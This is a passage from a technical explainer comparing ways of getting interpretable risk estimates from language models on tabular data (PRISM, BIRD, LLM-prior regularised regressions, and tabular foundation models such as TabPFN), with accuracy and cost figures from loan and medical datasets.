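Other differences are harder to explain. A glucose level of 117 contributed 0.98 for an otherwise healthy woman of 29, while a level of 224 contributed only 0.62 for a man of 68 with heart disease. The reference level was 90 in both cases. The fields may interact, for instance if the model gives raised glucose more weight in a young person.

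Noise is another possible explanation, and logits magnify it for people at low risk. A change in the model's answer from 1% to 2% raises the logit by 0.70, while a change from 50% to 51% raises it by only 0.04. Rounding to whole percentages could therefore produce much of the 0.98. Each contribution averages only ten comparisons, so rerunning the two cases with new random orders would help separate noise from interaction.

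The four loan examples in the paper have a similar problem. Compared with a reference debt-to-income ratio of 0.35, a ratio of 0.13 lowered the logit by 0.55 and one of 0.25 lowered it by 0.08, but a ratio of 0.17 had no effect. The sizes are also suspiciously alike. Of the 30 nonzero contributions in these examples, 24 are between 0.38 and 0.55 in size, whether they concern the interest rate, the length of the loan or the years in a job. The language model may often just classify a value as better or worse than the reference and then move its estimate by a standard amount, in which case the directions of the contributions are more informative than their sizes.

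### Accuracy and cost

Nan and colleagues compared PRISM with asking for the probability directly, using 300 cases from each of four datasets. The table shows how often each method scored a positive case, such as a borrower who defaulted, above a negative one:

| Model | Data | One direct answer | Mean of ten answers | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Income | 79.5% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
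| GPT-4.1-mini | Heart disease | 79.9% | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Stroke | 80.4% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Loans | 61.2% | 63.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Income | 85.5% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Heart disease | 81.2% | 81.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stroke | 83.6% | 83.5% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Loans | 53.6% | 52.8% | 65.4% |

PRISM did better than the mean of ten direct answers in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of the gains are small relative to the standard errors of its scores, which are 2 to 3 points. The gain was clearly larger for Gemini on loans, where the direct answers were barely better than guessing. At least on tables, then, people can get a readable sum without giving up accuracy. On hospital discharge notes, PRISM ranked patients slightly worse than the mean of five direct answers did, with both models.

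They do take longer, though. With ten fields and ten comparisons for each, the language model has to judge 200 descriptions per patient, which took GPT-4.1-mini 93 seconds on average. At that rate, a lender with 1,000 applications a day would need about 26 hours to process them one after another, so it would have to run many at once. Forecasts of apple prices from long text summaries took about 330 seconds each.

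### An explanation of a different number

PRISM explains its own estimate, which may be far from the one the language model gives directly. For one hospital patient, the model's direct estimate of the probability of readmission was 0.35, while PRISM's was 0.79. The patient was readmitted, so PRISM's estimate was better in this case, but PRISM's contributions can't explain the 0.35. The two estimates are 1.94 apart in logits, which is more than the largest single contribution in the stroke examples.

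PRISM collects new answers for every comparison instead of reusing stored readouts, and it takes its starting value from elsewhere. Its contributions therefore don't have to add up to the direct answer, which allows it to improve on that answer.

The gap doesn't matter to a lender that adopts PRISM as its scoring method, because the lender then decides each case by adding up the contributions. People can see that a missed payment added 1.15 to the logit, but not why the language model produced that number.

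### Fitting a table of probabilities with BIRD

An earlier method gives more regular contributions by allowing the language model less freedom. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has the model list the factors that could affect a decision, with a few possible values for each. The model then rates 128 random combinations of values on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the researchers convert these ratings into probabilities. A program searches for a probability for each value so that the combined results match the converted ratings as closely as possible.

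The formula for combining them multiplies the probabilities. If a low income has a default probability of 0.6, a high debt ratio 0.8 and a record without late payments 0.3, the result is

(0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.72

Adding the three logits gives the same answer: 0.405 + 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.944, which converts to a probability of 0.72. BIRD is therefore close to a logistic regression that learns from the language model's ratings, so it is a surrogate too. A high debt ratio contributes 1.386 whatever the other values are. Once the numbers are fitted, the language model only has to identify which values apply to a new case, while PRISM needs a new set of comparisons for each person.

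The regularity depends on strong assumptions. The formula treats the factors as independent, gives them equal weight and starts from a probability of 50%. It can't represent a rule in which either of two problems is enough on its own. It also needs categories instead of exact numbers. When Nan and colleagues tested BIRD, they had to divide blood pressure into ranges, so 131 and 139 counted as the same value.

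Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's estimates agreed with human judgements in 30% more cases than direct answers did. BIRD did worse in tests by Nan and colleagues, ranking cases better than a single direct answer in only two of eight comparisons and worse than PRISM in all eight. However, Nan and colleagues had modified BIRD for tables and were comparing it with PRISM, their own method.

### Using the language model to guide a regression

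If a lender has at least a few solved cases, it can train an ordinary regression and use the language model only for general knowledge. Zhu, Stanivuk and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating LLM Priors into Tabular Learners*, asked ChatGPT whether each column, such as age, goes up or down with the outcome. They recorded the answer as a prior of 1, −1 or 0 and trained a logistic regression to minimise

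prediction error + λ × Σ (coefficient − prior)²

For n solved cases, λ is 0.5 / √n, which is 0.125 for 16 cases and 0.031 for 256, so ChatGPT's output counts for less as the data grow. With few solved cases, this regression did better on average than TabLLM and all the conventional models in the comparison, but the advantage mostly disappeared with more cases.

A person can read the priors and correct them before training. ChatGPT also put categories in order, and it ranked types of chest pain wrongly for predicting heart disease. The mistake showed up in a more flexible version of the regression, where a curve that should have gone in one direction turned back. But the simple format loses information, such as ChatGPT's correct description of income as rising with age and later falling.

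Vukadin, Šilić and Delač (2025), in *Large Language Models as Attribution Regularizers for Efficient Model Training*, had language models write out their reasoning and then score each feature from −10 to 10. The researchers averaged five sets of scores, then trained a logistic regression to fit the solved cases while keeping the relative influence of its features close to the scores. They ran 21 tests, using three very small training sets from each of seven datasets. Scores from Llama 3.3 improved the regression in 15 tests, scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash in 19, and scores from GPT-4o-mini in 20.

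These scores resemble the self-explanations that AlMarri and colleagues found unreliable, but here they don't need to describe how the language model makes its own predictions. A statement that late payments raise the risk of default only has to be true of borrowers. The finished regression makes every prediction without the language model, so its coefficients give the same complete trace as in the loan example. But the lender needs cases with known outcomes, and loses whatever the language model could have inferred from an unusual combination of fields or a written note in the file.

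### Networks built for tables

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, TabICL and Nexus, are neural networks that learn from a table of rows with known answers and predict the answers for new rows without further training. Because TabPFN takes numbers directly, an analyst doesn't have to worry about tokens or how to phrase the question, and can change an income by any amount. These networks also handle large tables better than language models do. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens as text. That is far more than Claude accepts in one prompt, and would cost about 80 dollars per attempt even if it fitted.

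They lack the language model's general knowledge. Hegselmann and colleagues compared T0 with an early version of TabPFN in 2022. On the census data, T0 ranked people correctly 84% of the time without any solved cases, and TabPFN needed 128 cases to do as well. On Credit-g's loan applicants, T0 scored 69% after fine-tuning on four cases, against 58% for TabPFN. With 512 cases, TabPFN was slightly ahead, at 75% against 72%. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows why a lender with many past loans needs a language model less than one that is just starting out.

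A tabular foundation model is still a neural network, so it has no coefficient for income to look up. It makes sensitivity easier to measure, but explaining a rejection still requires choosing reference values for an attribution method and testing its scores.
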